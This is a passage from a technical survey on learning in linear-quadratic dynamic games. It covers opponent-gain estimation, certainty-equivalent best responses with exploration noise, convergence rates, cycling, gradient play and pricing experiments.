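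An opponent can also exploit a player that learns from its behaviour. Suppose player 2 deliberately keeps its gain at 0.1065. Player 1 keeps estimating player 2's weight as 0.158 and holds its own gain at 1.4106. Starting from x = 1, player 2's cost is then 0.341, compared with 0.382 at the true equilibrium, and player 1's cost is 2.92 instead of 2.62. Player 1 would lose just as much if it best-responded to the observed gain without estimating costs. PACE does not protect against this because player 1 assumes that player 2 acts on its real costs, and after a while a constant gain of 0.1065 looks like the choice of a player whose weight really is 0.158.

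## Fitting a model and best-responding without knowing anyone's costs

Player 2's costs affect player 1 only through the gain that player 2 uses, so player 1 doesn't need to infer those costs from player 2's behavior. It can estimate how the state moves while player 2 follows its current policy, solve the resulting one-player regulator problem, and repeat both steps when player 2 changes its policy.

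A player that learns this way responds only to its opponent's recent behavior. When every player does this, they follow approximate best-response dynamics, also called best-response iteration. They reach an equilibrium if their estimates become accurate and exact best-response dynamics would converge.

### Estimating the opponent's gain

*Adaptive State Feedback Nash Strategies for Linear Quadratic Discrete-Time Games* (Shen and Cruz, 2008) presents a scheme of this kind for two players with one-dimensional actions. Both players know the dynamics, but each knows only its own cost. At every step, each player predicts the next state from its current estimate of the opponent's gain, corrects the estimate if the prediction is wrong, and solves a Riccati equation for its best response. Shen and Cruz describe this as a form of fictitious play, in which each player assumes its opponents follow fixed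 strategies and best-responds to its beliefs about those strategies.

In the running example, player 1 predicts that the next state will be 2x + u₁ − k̂x, where k̂ is its estimate of k₂. The prediction error is proportional to (k₂ − k̂)x. With the simplest settings of the update rule, player 1 moves its estimate a fraction x²/(1 + x²) of the way to the true gain, which is half the distance when x = 1 and about one per cent when x = 0.1. If the state starts at 1 and halves at every step, the corrections shrink so fast that 37 per cent of the initial error in k̂ always remains.

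Shen and Cruz keep the state moving by giving both players a moving target and changing each player's cost to penalize deviations from it. Both players must know the target and agree on how to share the steady effort of following it. Two controllers of the same machine could do this, but competing firms probably could not.

Shen and Cruz prove that the gains converge to equilibrium when the coupled Riccati equations have a unique positive semidefinite solution. Their proof relies on a best response to a best response being closer to equilibrium than the original gain. Uniqueness guarantees this property for two players and a one-dimensional state, but a four-player example later in this section has a unique equilibrium from which best responses move away.

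### When the dynamics are unknown

A player who does not know the matrices A and Bᵢ can try to estimate them as well. *Towards a Theory of Stochastic Adaptive Differential Games* (Li and Guo, 2011) studies a two-player zero-sum game in continuous time where both players know A but not B₁ or B₂. A shared estimator uses both players' actions to fit B₁ and B₂ by weighted least squares, and each player then uses the equilibrium strategy for the fitted game. The method sometimes shifts the estimates at random so that the fitted game has a solution. It also adds random inputs to both players' actions, which shrink over time but slowly enough for the estimates to converge to the true matrices.

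Liu and Guo (2022), in *Stochastic Adaptive Linear Quadratic Differential Games*, extended the result to games where A is also unknown. They proved that the system remains stable and that play approaches the Nash equilibrium. Neither result covers private objectives, because in a zero-sum game each player's cost is the negative of the other's.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Linear-Quadratic Discrete-Time Dynamic Games with Unknown Dynamics*, study games that are not zero-sum but still assume that everyone's costs are known. The players compute equilibria from recordings of all players' past inputs and outputs, without estimating the matrices. The recordings have to be varied enough. Suppose the players in the running example want to plan ten steps ahead and cut the recordings into windows of 12 consecutive steps. They need 25 linearly independent windows, two for each step because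 two players act, and one for the starting state. A single recording would have to be at least 36 steps long. A recording of players who used fixed gains without any noise would not be varied enough at any length, because its first state determines everything after it.

Huang and colleagues criticise earlier methods that require players to carry out scheduled experiments together, because a player could lower its own cost by departing from the schedule. Their method instead uses data recorded before the game starts, which must include every player's actions.

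### Learning from the state and one's own actions

Chu and colleagues remove this requirement. Their players see only the state and their own actions, and each behaves as if it were controlling an unknown linear system alone:

x(t+1) = a + A′x(t) + B′uᵢ(t) + noise.

Time is divided into epochs, and each player does the following:

1. During an epoch, it uses a fixed linear policy, uᵢ = −Kᵢx + fᵢ, and adds random noise to every action. The constant fᵢ is needed in problems such as the sticky-price market, where the price does not settle at zero.
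2. At the end of the epoch, it regresses the next state on the current state, its own action and a constant, using only the data from that epoch.
3. It solves the one-player control problem for the fitted model. If that problem has no finite solution, it uses the previous epoch's model instead.
4. It adopts the resulting policy and starts a longer epoch with weaker noise.

Epoch lengths grow by a factor λ, such as 1.1 or 2. In an epoch of length τ, the noise size is proportional to τ^(−ν), where ν is between 0 and ½. Players can update at different times, as long as the differences in timing stay bounded while the epochs grow.

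Control theorists already used this algorithm for a single controller. Exploration noise makes the model more accurate but adds to the cost. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, showed that the extra cost of acting on an estimated model is proportional to the square of the estimation error. After T steps with noise of variance σ², the squared error is roughly 1/(σ²T), which adds about 1/σ² to the cost over T steps. The noise itself adds about Tσ². The total extra cost is smallest when σ² is about T^(−1/2), and it then grows like √T. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate, apart from logarithmic factors. A noise variance of T^(−1/2) corresponds to ν = ¼ in Chu and colleagues' notation.

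### Why the wrong model produces a best response

The player's model is wrong because it leaves out the other players. But during an epoch, the others' actions are linear functions of the state plus independent noise, so the true dynamics from player i's point of view are

x(t+1) = A₋ᵢx(t) + Bᵢuᵢ(t) + a constant + noise,

where A₋ᵢ = A − Σⱼ≠ᵢ BⱼKⱼ, as before. This has the same form as the player's model. The regression therefore estimates A₋ᵢ instead of A, and the others' exploration looks like slightly larger random shocks.

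To see this in the running example, add a small random shock to the state at each step, which leaves the equilibrium gains unchanged. If player 2 uses a gain of 0.191, player 1's regression gives approximately

x(t+1) = 1.809x(t) + u₁(t).

The state would double at each step if nobody acted, but player 1 concludes that it would grow by only 81 per cent. The best gain for player 1's model is nevertheless 1.309, which is also the best response to player 2's gain of 0.191. Player 1 never learns the coefficient 2 or player 2's gain, because its best response depends only on the difference between them.

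Chu and colleagues prove this equivalence for the general game. Each new policy is a best response to the policies the other players used in the previous epoch, plus an error that shrinks as the epochs get longer.

### Why every player must explore

Suppose player 1 uses a gain of 1.309 and adds no noise to its actions, while player 2's gain is 0.191. Then u₁ = −1.309x throughout player 1's data, and the state halves at every step apart from shocks. The true model, with coefficients 1.809 on the state and 1 on the action, fits these data. So does a model with coefficients 0.5 and 0, in which player 1's actions have no effect. If player 1 believed the second model, it would stop acting, and the state would then grow by 81 per cent per step.

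More data of the same kind would not help. The small penalty on large coefficients in Chu and colleagues' regression would select one of the models that fit, with coefficients of about 0.184 and −0.241. The player would then believe that pushing the state up moves it down. Its new gain would be −0.011, and the state would again grow without limit. The random noise prevents this by varying the player's action independently of the state.

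Each player's noise must also be independent of the other players' noise. Suppose both players in the running example have a gain of 0.699 and use the same random number generator with the same seed. Their noise is then identical, so the state moves twice as far as player 1's noise alone would move it. Player 1's regression gives x(t+1) = 2x(t) + 2u₁(t), and its best gain for that model is 0.809. Player 2 computes the same gain. Each player's cost falls from 1.159 to 1.059, the lowest possible when both use the same gain. These gains are not a Nash equilibrium, since either player could lower its cost by 0.12 by switching to a gain of 0.576. They are also unstable, because a small difference between them grows by about 8 per cent with each update.

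Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, analyse the same bias in markets without a changing state. Sellers experiment with their prices in batches, estimate demand from the latest batch, and move their prices towards the estimated optimum. If the experiments are independent, prices converge to the Nash equilibrium under conditions on demand. Prices settle above the equilibrium if the experiments are positively correlated and sellers see only their own prices. Light and Wang note that experiments could become correlated without any agreement, for example because sellers use the same repricing software or update their prices at the same hours.

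Using old data can cause a similar bias even when the noise is independent. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers who ignore their competitors and fit demand to their entire price history. In one of their simulated markets, each of two sellers faces demand of 2.5 − p + 0.4p′, where p is its own price and p′ its rival's. The Nash price is 1.56, and the price that maximises the sellers' joint revenue is 2.08. If exploration fades over time, the sellers' prices can drift in the same direction, and each seller then attributes part of the effect of its rival's price to its own. Let r be the slope from a regression of the rival's past prices on the seller's own. When r is the same for both sellers, prices settle at

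2.5/(1.6 − 0.4r),

which is the Nash price for r = 0 and the joint-revenue price for r = 1. Three simulations with identical settings ended near the Nash price, near the joint-revenue price and in between.

Wu and Zeevi prove that prices converge to the Nash equilibrium if the sellers never reduce their exploration, but exploring costs them revenue in every period. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds prices above the Nash equilibrium when firms explore only in an initial phase and then rely on a model that omits their competitors.

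Chu and colleagues' players avoid the problem with old data by discarding it. Within an epoch, the other players' gains are fixed, so their actions vary only with the state, which the regression includes, and with independent noise. This is why the players can let exploration fade and still reach the Nash equilibrium.

### The conditions and the rate

Chu and colleagues' theorem has four conditions. Each player must choose its gain and constant from a bounded set.

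- Against any policies the others are allowed to use, each player has a unique best response, which does not depend on the starting state and varies continuously with the others' policies.
- When all players best-respond at once, their combined distance from equilibrium shrinks by at least a factor ζ < 1, wherever they start. This implies that the equilibrium is unique.
- Every combination of allowed gains makes the state decay. More precisely, the closed-loop matrix must always have norm below 1.
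- A small error in a player's fitted model causes at most a proportional error in the policy it computes.

The third condition is very restrictive. The allowed sets include a gain of zero, so the state must decay even if nobody acts. The running example fails this condition because its state doubles when nobody acts, and it fails the second because it has three equilibria. A version with 0.5 in place of 2, and gains between −0.2 and 0.2, satisfies both conditions if there is little discounting. Its closed-loop coefficient never exceeds 0.9, and a player's best response changes by less than half as much as the opponent's gain.

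Players cannot check these conditions themselves, because the checks require the true dynamics and everyone's costs.

Let eₖ be the players' distance from equilibrium after the kth update. Each update reduces the previous distance by the factor ζ and adds an error ξₖ from estimation and exploration:

eₖ ≤ ζeₖ₋₁ + Cξₖ,

where C is a constant. In the long run, eₖ shrinks at the rate of the slowest of three terms.

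The first is the convergence of best responses themselves. Epoch lengths grow by a factor λ, so players have made about ln t/ln λ updates by time t. With exact best responses, the distance would therefore fall to ζ^(ln t/ln λ) = t^(ln ζ/ln λ).

The second is estimation error. In an epoch of length τ with noise of size τ^(−ν), the total squared noise is about τ × τ^(−2ν) = τ^(1−2ν). The regression error is proportional to one over the square root of that total, or τ^(−(1/2−ν)). Suppose the shocks in the running example have standard deviation 1 and ν = ¼. In an epoch of 10,000 steps, the noise has size 0.1, and player 1's estimate of the effect of its own action has a typical error of 0.1. In an epoch of 160,000 steps, both fall to 0.05, so halving the error takes an epoch 16 times as long.

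The third is exploration, which the proof bounds by the size of the noise, τ^(−ν). In the sticky-price market this bound is probably too loose for the policies, because the formula for a firm's best policy does not contain the noise. The firms' actions still differ from equilibrium by noise of this size.

Combining the three terms, the distance from equilibrium at time t is of order t^(−q), apart from logarithmic factors, with

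q = min{−ln ζ/ln λ, ½ − max ν, min ν},

where max ν and min ν are the largest and smallest exponents used by any player. The convergence holds with probability one, and it applies to the policies in use at time t, not to an average over time.

The exponent q is at most ¼, and reaches it only if every player chooses ν = ¼ and ζ is at most λ^(−1/4). The best ν for a lone controller is therefore also the best for the game. Updating more often helps when best responses converge slowly. For ζ = 0.9, q is 0.15 if epochs double in length and 0.25 if they grow by 10 per cent. Even at q = ¼, reducing the error by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as long.

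### Experiments with sticky prices

Chu and colleagues tested the algorithm in markets with two firms that have different marginal costs. They used three levels of price stickiness s, the weight of the current price in next period's price. For each level they ran 200 simulations, with 130 policy updates over about 7.2 × 10⁸ periods. Each epoch was 10 per cent longer than the last, and ν was ¼. These markets meet all the theorem's conditions, and ζ is well below the threshold of 0.977, so the predicted exponent is 0.25.

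| Price stickiness s | ζ | Measured exponent, gain | Measured exponent, constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.583 | 0.270 | 0.257 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.250 | 0.274 |
| 0.8 | 0.532 | 0.249 | 0.255 |

With s = 0.8, the firms approach an equilibrium in which, at price p, the first produces 0.652p − 7.0 units and the second 0.652p − 15.7. At the average price of 48, they produce about 24 and 16 units.

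The measured exponents agree with the theorem, but learning at this rate is very slow. For s = 0.8, the fitted curve implies an average error in the gain of about 3 per cent after 7 million periods and 1 per cent after 720 million. A firm that changed its output every minute would need 13 years to get within 3 per cent. The firms in the simulation also have a discount factor of 0.8, so profit 21 periods ahead counts for less than a hundredth of profit today. Such firms would care far more about how they do in the first few periods than about where learning ends up.

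Learning also does more harm when prices are stickier. With s = 0.8, total surplus (firms' profits plus consumers' gains) stayed below its equilibrium value throughout the transition, whereas with s = 0.2 it was slightly above. In both cases output was more concentrated in one firm than at equilibrium, and the difference was larger with stickier prices.

If the market's total output is published, each firm can subtract its own output to find its competitors' total. It then runs one regression to learn how total output affects the price, and another to learn how its competitors' output depends on the price. In 200 simulations with s = 0.8, firms that saw the total came within 1 per cent of the equilibrium policies about six times faster than firms that did not, and lost less profit on the way. Chu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the additional information in the other firms' exploration,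 which a firm that doesn't see the total can only treat as noise, but they have not proved that learning is faster in general. Observing rivals also helps sellers in Wu and Zeevi's static markets, where those who include competitors' prices in their demand model earn more than those who do not.

The algorithm also came close to equilibrium when demand was mildly nonlinear. When Chu and colleagues raised total output in the demand function to the power 0.9 or 1.1, the firms settled on linear policies that differed from the true, nonlinear equilibrium by about 0.4 and 0.2 units of output, respectively, compared with typical outputs of 10 to 30.

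### When best responses do not converge

The running example violates the theorem's conditions, but its best-response dynamics are simple enough to follow by hand. Taking the best response to a gain, and then the best response to that, returns the original gain only at the three equilibria. Repeating these two steps converges to 0.191 from any starting gain below 0.699 and to 1.309 from any above it.

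If both players start at 0 and take turns, beginning with player 1, they produce the sequence from the previous section (1.538, 0.107, 1.411, 0.149 and so on), which approaches 1.309 for player 1 and 0.191 for player 2. Player 1 moves when nobody is controlling the state, so it provides nearly all the control and leaves little for player 2.

Moving first is not always a disadvantage. Player 1's starting gain has no effect because player 1 replaces it immediately, so the outcome depends on player 2's starting gain. If that gain is above 0.699, player 1 responds with a low gain and player 2 ends up doing more of the work.

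When both players update at the same time, each player's gain after two updates is the double response to its own earlier gain. If one player's gain starts above 0.699 and the other's below, the players converge to the equilibrium in which the player that started higher has the high gain. If both gains start on the same side of 0.699, they end up in the cycle described earlier, alternating together between 0.191 and 1.309. With starting gains drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the players converge about 45 per cent of the time and cycle otherwise.

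The cycle is dangerous as well as inefficient, because the closed-loop coefficient is 1.618 whenever both gains are 0.191. In an epoch of 100 steps, the state would grow by a factor of about 10²¹. It shrinks again once both gains are 1.309, but few real systems would survive until then. Longer epochs give more accurate estimates but let the state grow even larger.

Chu and colleagues observed both explosions and cycles when they simulated markets and games that violate their conditions:

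| Condition violated | Runs | State explodes | Policies cycle | Policies converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms; some allowed gains make the price unstable | 200 | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Four firms; one equilibrium, but an unstable one | 200 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two players; at least two equilibria, and the state grows if nobody acts | 100 | 35% | 36% | 29% |

In the two-firm market, best responses converge from any starting point as long as the price remains stable. Every run that did not diverge reached the equilibrium.

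The four-firm market shows that a unique equilibrium does not guarantee convergence. A small deviation from equilibrium grows by 11.6 per cent with each round of best responses. When all four firms produce too much, they all respond to the low price by cutting output at once, and the market then has too little. The policies end up alternating between two points, as in the running example. This cannot happen with two players, a one-dimensional state and a unique equilibrium, because the double response then has only one fixed point, and repeating it converges to that point from any starting gain.

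The third game resembles the running example. Chu and colleagues found two equilibria, both stable under small disturbances, and 24 per cent of the runs ended at one and 5 per cent at the other. The double response must have another fixed point between two stable ones, so the game also has a third, unstable equilibrium. The runs differed in their random starting guesses and noise, and the players could not have predicted the outcome.

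The random differences in timing did not prevent these cycles because they are bounded, while the epochs keep growing. After a while, nearly all of a player's data come from a period in which the others used their previous policies. Players would have a better chance of avoiding the cycles if each skipped some updates at random. If both players in the running example have a gain of 0.191 and only player 1 updates, it switches to 1.309, and they reach an equilibrium.

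Moving only part of the way towards the best response also helps, and Light and Wang's sellers do this. If both players in the running example start at 1 and move halfway at each update, their gains go to 0.695 and then to 0.699. As with smooth adjustment earlier, they then gradually drift to one of the unequal equilibria, without going through an unstable cycle. In the four-firm market, moving halfway would turn the growing oscillation into one that shrinks by more than 90 per cent per update. Chu and colleagues' theorem does not cover these partial updates. A player can also take small steps without fitting a model, by following the gradient of its own cost.

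## Gradient descent on one's own cost from bandit feedback

A player who fits no model can still improve its gain by trial. It estimates whether a slightly higher gain would raise or lower its cost, moves a short distance in the cheaper direction, and repeats. When all players do this at once, each on its own cost, the result is gradient play:

kᵢ(new) = kᵢ − η ∂Jᵢ/∂kᵢ,

where η is the step size. A player needs only the slope of its own cost in its own gain. It can estimate that slope from the costs of a few runs, without knowing the dynamics or seeing its rivals' actions or even the state.

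### Estimating a slope from costs

Suppose both players in the running example use a gain of 0.8, so that the closed loop is 0.4 and each has a cost of 1.060 from x = 1. Player 1 tries 0.85 in one run and 0.75 in another, while player 2 keeps its gain. Player 1's costs in these runs are 1.108 and 1.019. Dividing their unrounded difference by 0.1, the distance between the two gains, gives a slope of 0.895, compared with 0.896 from differentiating the cost formula. With a step size of 0.1, player 1 would lower its gain to 0.71.

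This is the two-point estimate. A gain matrix with d entries would need 2d runs if the player varied one entry at a time, so the usual method varies all of them together. The player draws a random direction u of length 1, tries the gains K + ru and K − ru, and computes

(d/2r) [J(K + ru) − J(K − ru)] u.

For a small perturbation size r, the difference in cost is about 2r times the slope along u, so the estimate is a vector along u scaled by about d times that slope. A single estimate can point well away from the gradient, but the average over all directions is the gradient. The factor d is needed because a random direction captures, on average, only 1/d of the squared length of the gradient.

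The one-point estimate, (d/r) J(K + ru) u, uses a single run. It contains the large term (d/r) J(K) u, which is unrelated to the slope and cancels only on average, because u and −u are equally likely. In the running example with r = 0.05, player 1 gets either 22.2 or −20.4. These average to the correct 0.895, but each is off by about 21. Player 1 would need about 45,000 runs to reduce the standard error to 0.1, whereas two runs are enough for the two-point estimate.

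A larger perturbation makes the one-point estimate less erratic but moves the trials away from the gain whose slope the player wants. At (0.8, 0.8), where the exact slope is 0.896, the trade-off looks like this:

| Perturbation r | Two-point slope (also the average one-point slope) | Typical error of a single one-point estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.895 | 21.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.872 | 5.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.689 | 3.5 |
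| 0.6 | no finite value | no finite value |

The last row has no finite value because a gain of 0.2 for player 1 makes the closed-loop coefficient exactly 1. Very small perturbations also make the two-point estimate inaccurate if the player measures its costs with error. With independent errors of standard deviation 0.1 in the two costs, the slope has an error of about 1.4 at r = 0.05 and 0.35 at r = 0.2.

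Malik, Pananjady and colleagues (2018), in *Derivative-Free Methods for Policy Optimization*, worked out the best choice of r for a lone controller that observes only the total cost of each run. For the controller to come within ε of the lowest possible cost, r can be of order √ε, because the bias of the gradient estimate is at most proportional to r and the resulting excess cost is proportional to the square of the bias. The variance of the one-point estimate is then of order 1/r², or 1/ε. To limit the effect of this noise, the controller has to shrink its step size to order ε², so it needs about 1/ε² runs. The variance of the two-point estimate stays bounded as r shrinks, so a step size of order ε is enough and the number of runs falls to about 1/ε.

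### Estimating a slope while others learn

The two-point estimate requires both runs to have the same random events, which in the simplest case means the same starting state. This is easy to arrange in a simulator but hard elsewhere. A firm, for example, cannot rerun last month's market with a different output. Malik and colleagues point out that two separate one-point runs are no substitute, because chance differences between them add to the measured difference in cost.

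In a game, the other players' policies must also be the same in both runs. Hambly, Xu and Yang (2021), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium...*, ensure this by having one player perturb its policy while the others keep theirs fixed. The players then need a schedule for taking turns, which they cannot arrange if they do not know of one another.

If both players in the running example perturb their gains at once, the change in each player's cost reflects both perturbations. Suppose both gains start at 0.8 and r = 0.05. If the gains go up together and then down together, player 1's costs are 1.069 and 1.083, and it estimates a slope of −0.15. If the gains move in opposite directions, it estimates 1.90. When the directions are independent, the two cases are equally common and the estimates average 0.88, close to the correct slope. Player 1 still learns the right slope, but more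 slowly.

When the directions always coincide, player 1 sees only the −0.15. It then descends the cost both players would have if they always changed their gains together, and both gains end up at 0.809, which minimises that cost. These gains are not an equilibrium, and neither were those reached in the previous section by players who fitted models with identical noise.

A player can avoid needing two matched runs by perturbing an action instead of its gain. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) adds random noise to the first action of a run and multiplies the run's cost by that noise to estimate the gradient. This one-point estimate needs only one cost observation but has high variance.

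### Infinite costs

At (0.5, 0.5) the closed-loop coefficient is exactly 1, so the state never decays. Each player incurs a cost of 0.5 at every step, and its total cost is infinite. A player that stops each trial after 20 steps would record a cost of 10, which looks high but ordinary.

Problems begin before that point. At (0.55, 0.55) each player's cost is 2.91. If player 1 tries gains 0.1 higher and lower, the lower one brings the closed loop to 1, where the cost is infinite. With 0.05 instead, both costs are finite, but the estimated slope is −29 when the true slope is −22. The step size is an even greater danger. A step size of 0.1 moves the gains by 0.09 at (0.8, 0.8), but at (0.55, 0.55) it sends both gains to 2.73. The closed loop is then −3.45, so the state more than triples in magnitude at every time step.

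According to Fazel and colleagues, standard results on gradient descent do not apply directly, mainly because they assume that the slope changes at a bounded rate, whereas the cost of a linear policy rises to infinity at the edge of the stable region. Malik and colleagues start from a gain with finite cost and take steps small enough that, with high probability, the excess over the lowest cost never exceeds ten times its initial value. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Policy Optimization via Zeroth-Order Estimation* (2025) also restricts the perturbation size r so that every perturbed policy still stabilises the system.

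A lone controller can find a safe r by starting cautiously, but in a game the safe range depends on the other players' gains. When player 2's gain is 0.8, player 1 can keep the state from growing with any gain between 0.2 and 2.2. If player 2 lowers its gain to 0.5, that range becomes 0.5 to 2.5, and a trial at 0.4, which used to be safe, makes the state grow.

Discounting widens the safe range. With γ = 0.5, each player's cost at (0.4, 0.4) is 1.46, although the state grows by 20 per cent per step. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) uses two-point estimates of a discounted cost to find a stabilising policy for a single controller. Players in a game could start the same way if they see their costs at each step and can apply the discount themselves. They would then have to raise γ towards its true value, because the state can still grow at an equilibrium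 of a heavily discounted game.

### Every stationary point is an equilibrium

Gradient play stops only where the gradient of each player's cost with respect to their own strategy is zero. In most games some of these points are not Nash equilibria, because the gradient can also be zero at a player's worst choice or at one that is only locally best. Mazumdar and colleagues proved in 2019 that in linear-quadratic games all of these points are equilibria.

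The gradient of player i's cost is a product of two factors:

2(RᵢKᵢ − BᵢᵀPᵢF) Σ,

where F and Pᵢ are the closed-loop and cost matrices for the current gains, and Σ is the expected sum of xxᵀ along a run. If the starting states vary in every direction, Σ is invertible and cannot make the product zero. The gradient is then zero only if RᵢKᵢ = BᵢᵀPᵢF, which is the gain equation from the coupled Riccati equations. In the running example the gradient is 2(kᵢ − pᵢc)/(1 − c²), and it vanishes when kᵢ = pᵢc.

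Fazel and colleagues' result for the regulator problem, mentioned earlier, implies that a player whose gradient is zero is best-responding. The result follows from gradient domination, which means that a policy's cost exceeds the best possible cost by at most a constant times the squared size of the gradient. This holds even though the cost of a linear policy isn't convex, and with three or more state variables the midpoint between two stabilising gain matrices can fail to stabilise the system.

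So if the gains converge while the system stays stable, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. But they may not converge, or may never approach some of the equilibria.

### Why gradient play can avoid an equilibrium

With a single controller, each gradient step lowers the controller's cost. In a game, player 1's step lowers player 1's cost if player 2's policy stays fixed, but player 2 also updates and may raise player 1's cost by more than player 1's step lowered it. As a result, no single quantity is guaranteed to decrease from one update to the next.

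Mazumdar, Ratliff, Jordan and Sastry showed that this can prevent even local convergence. They consider equilibria that are strict saddle points of gradient play. The relevant matrix is the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every player's slope with respect to every player's gains. An eigenvalue with a positive real part corresponds to directions in which gradient play returns to the equilibrium after a small disturbance, and one with a negative real part to directions in which it moves away. A strict saddle has eigenvalues of both kinds and none with a real part of zero. The proof that players avoid it has four steps:

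1. Near the equilibrium, the slopes change at a rate of at most some number L.
2. If all step sizes are below 1/L, no two nearby sets of gains lead to the same gains after an update. The update can therefore be run backwards, and it is smooth in both directions.
3. By a standard result on dynamical systems, the stable manifold theorem, any gains that stay close to the saddle for ever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all gains. Such a surface has zero volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper.
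4. A sequence of gains that converges to the saddle must eventually be on that surface. Its starting point is therefore one that reaches the surface after one update, or two, or some other finite number. Running the update backwards keeps a set of zero volume at zero volume, and adding up countably many such sets still gives zero.

Players who pick their starting gains at random near a saddle therefore have zero probability of converging to it, however small their steps. Estimating the gradient does not help. Mazumdar and colleagues note that players with unbiased noisy estimates follow the same dynamics on average, and the noise pushes them off the surface if they start on it.

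### How common avoided equilibria are

To find such games, Mazumdar and colleagues sampled two-player games with two state variables and one action per player. They fixed player 1's weights and the effect of its action. For each of many settings of player 2's weights and the effect of its action, they drew 1,000 matrices A with entries uniform between 0 and 1. They computed an equilibrium of each game with an iterative solver and checked the eigenvalues of the Jacobian there.

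The equilibrium was a strict saddle in 0 to 25 per cent of games, depending on the setting. When player 2's action affected only the second state variable, the share was at least 5 per cent for every weight tested. Another sweep varied the effect of player 2's action on the first state variable from −0.5 to 0.5 and produced no saddles. The two results are hard to reconcile, because the second range includes an effect of zero, as in the first result.

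In two of the sampled games, Mazumdar and colleagues also ran gradient play, with a step size of 0.05 and starting gains within 0.25 of the equilibrium. From different starting points, the gains moved away from the equilibrium and settled into the same cycle around it. The average of the players' strategies over time was not an equilibrium, although it is in some simpler games where strategies cycle. These cycles are not caused by steps that are too long, as oscillations in ordinary optimisation usually are.

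The 25 per cent figure may overstate how often gradient play fails to reach an equilibrium. The solver returned one equilibrium per game, and the search did not check for others. Gradient play avoids an equilibrium that is a strict saddle, but the players may still converge to another one. Hambly and colleagues also remark that it isn't clear whether the equilibria in these games are unique. The cycles are stronger evidence of failure, but they come from two games.

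### The running example

The running example has an equilibrium that gradient play avoids and two that it reaches. Subtracting player 2's slope from player 1's gives

2(1 − 2c)(k₁ − k₂)/(1 − c²)².

The difference between the players' gains grows when the closed loop c is above ½, because the player with the higher gain then has the lower slope, and it shrinks when c is below ½. At the equal equilibrium c is 0.603, so any difference grows. At the two unequal equilibria c is exactly ½.

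The Jacobian leads to the same conclusion. At (0.699, 0.699) it is 4.93 times the matrix with rows (1.375, 1.580) and (1.580, 1.375), whose eigenvalues are 2.955 and −0.205. The positive eigenvalue corresponds to changes in which both gains rise or fall together, which the players correct quickly, and the negative one to changes in which one gain rises and the other falls.

Suppose the players start with gains of 0.71 and 0.69 and use a step size of 0.05. The difference between the gains grows by about 5 per cent per update at first. After a little over a hundred updates, the gains are about 1.27 and 0.22, close to the equilibrium at 1.309 and 0.191. With small steps, the player that starts with the higher gain always ends up doing nearly all the work. The Bendixson–Dulac criterion, a standard test for motion in the plane, rules out cycles in this game, so every stabilising start with unequal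 gains leads to one of the unequal equilibria.

Only players who start with exactly equal gains and use exact slopes reach the equal equilibrium. With estimated slopes, the first random error makes the gains unequal. The players' total cost is 2.32 at the equal equilibrium and 3.00 at either of the others, so gradient play usually misses the equilibrium with the lowest total cost.

### What followed

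In the main reply, Hambly and colleagues (2021) proved that the natural gradient method, a rescaled form of gradient play, converges to the equilibrium in games with a fixed number of steps and random shocks to the state, if there is enough noise in the system.

They also reran one of the two cycling games over ten steps. When the starting gains were within 0.25 or 0.30 of the equilibrium, both players' costs came within 0.5 per cent of their equilibrium values in 1,000 updates, with or without noise. When the gains started 0.42 away, with no noise and a step size of 0.001 for both players, the method diverged. It converged when they raised player 2's step size to 0.01, or when they kept the step sizes equal and started within 0.16 of the equilibrium.

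These runs are consistent with the 2019 result because the game is different. In a ten-step game, each player has a separate gain for every step, and the equilibrium is unique under a condition that Hambly and colleagues verify. The finite-horizon version of the running example also has separate gains. A natural gradient update for the last step's gains does not depend on earlier gains, so the last gains settle first, then those of the step before, and so on backwards. With equal final costs and a long horizon, the early gains reach 0.699, as in the backward recursion described earlier, whereas players with a single fixed gain avoid this equilibrium.

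Noise does not have the same effect when each player uses a constant gain. With random shocks in the running example, each player's average cost per step is Jᵢ multiplied by the variance of the shocks. This multiplies all the slopes by the same positive factor, so the equal equilibrium is still a saddle.

Hambly and colleagues also tested a version in which players estimate their gradients from costs, in a two-player, five-step game. Each player used 200 perturbed runs per step of the game, so each update took 2,000 runs in total. With very little noise, the method diverged. With a noise variance of 0.1, the costs came within 5 per cent of their equilibrium values in 300 updates, or 600,000 runs. That many runs is feasible in a simulator but not for two firms in a real market.

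In September 2026, *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) still cited the two results together, one as the limitation of gradient methods in LQ games and the other as the guarantee for finite horizons. Other work looks for further classes of LQ games in which gradient play converges. For example, *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) analyses independent gradient descent in continuous-time games where a single function approximately tracks every player's gain from changing its own policy.

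### Unequal step sizes

Players who learn separately usually have different step sizes. Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates*, prove that gradient play that starts near a stable equilibrium still converges if the step sizes suit the Jacobian there. Changing one player's step size changes the path that play takes and which starting points lead to each equilibrium.

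In the running example, when the players start with equal gains, their step sizes determine which one ends up with the larger gain. Suppose player 1 uses a step size of 0.1 and player 2 uses 0.05. If both gains start at 1, both players initially lower them, but player 1 does so faster and ends up at 0.191 with a cost of 0.382. If both gains start at 0.6, both players initially raise them, and player 1 again moves faster but ends up at 1.309 with a cost of 2.618. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that the slower learner generally does better, but here that depends on where the players start.

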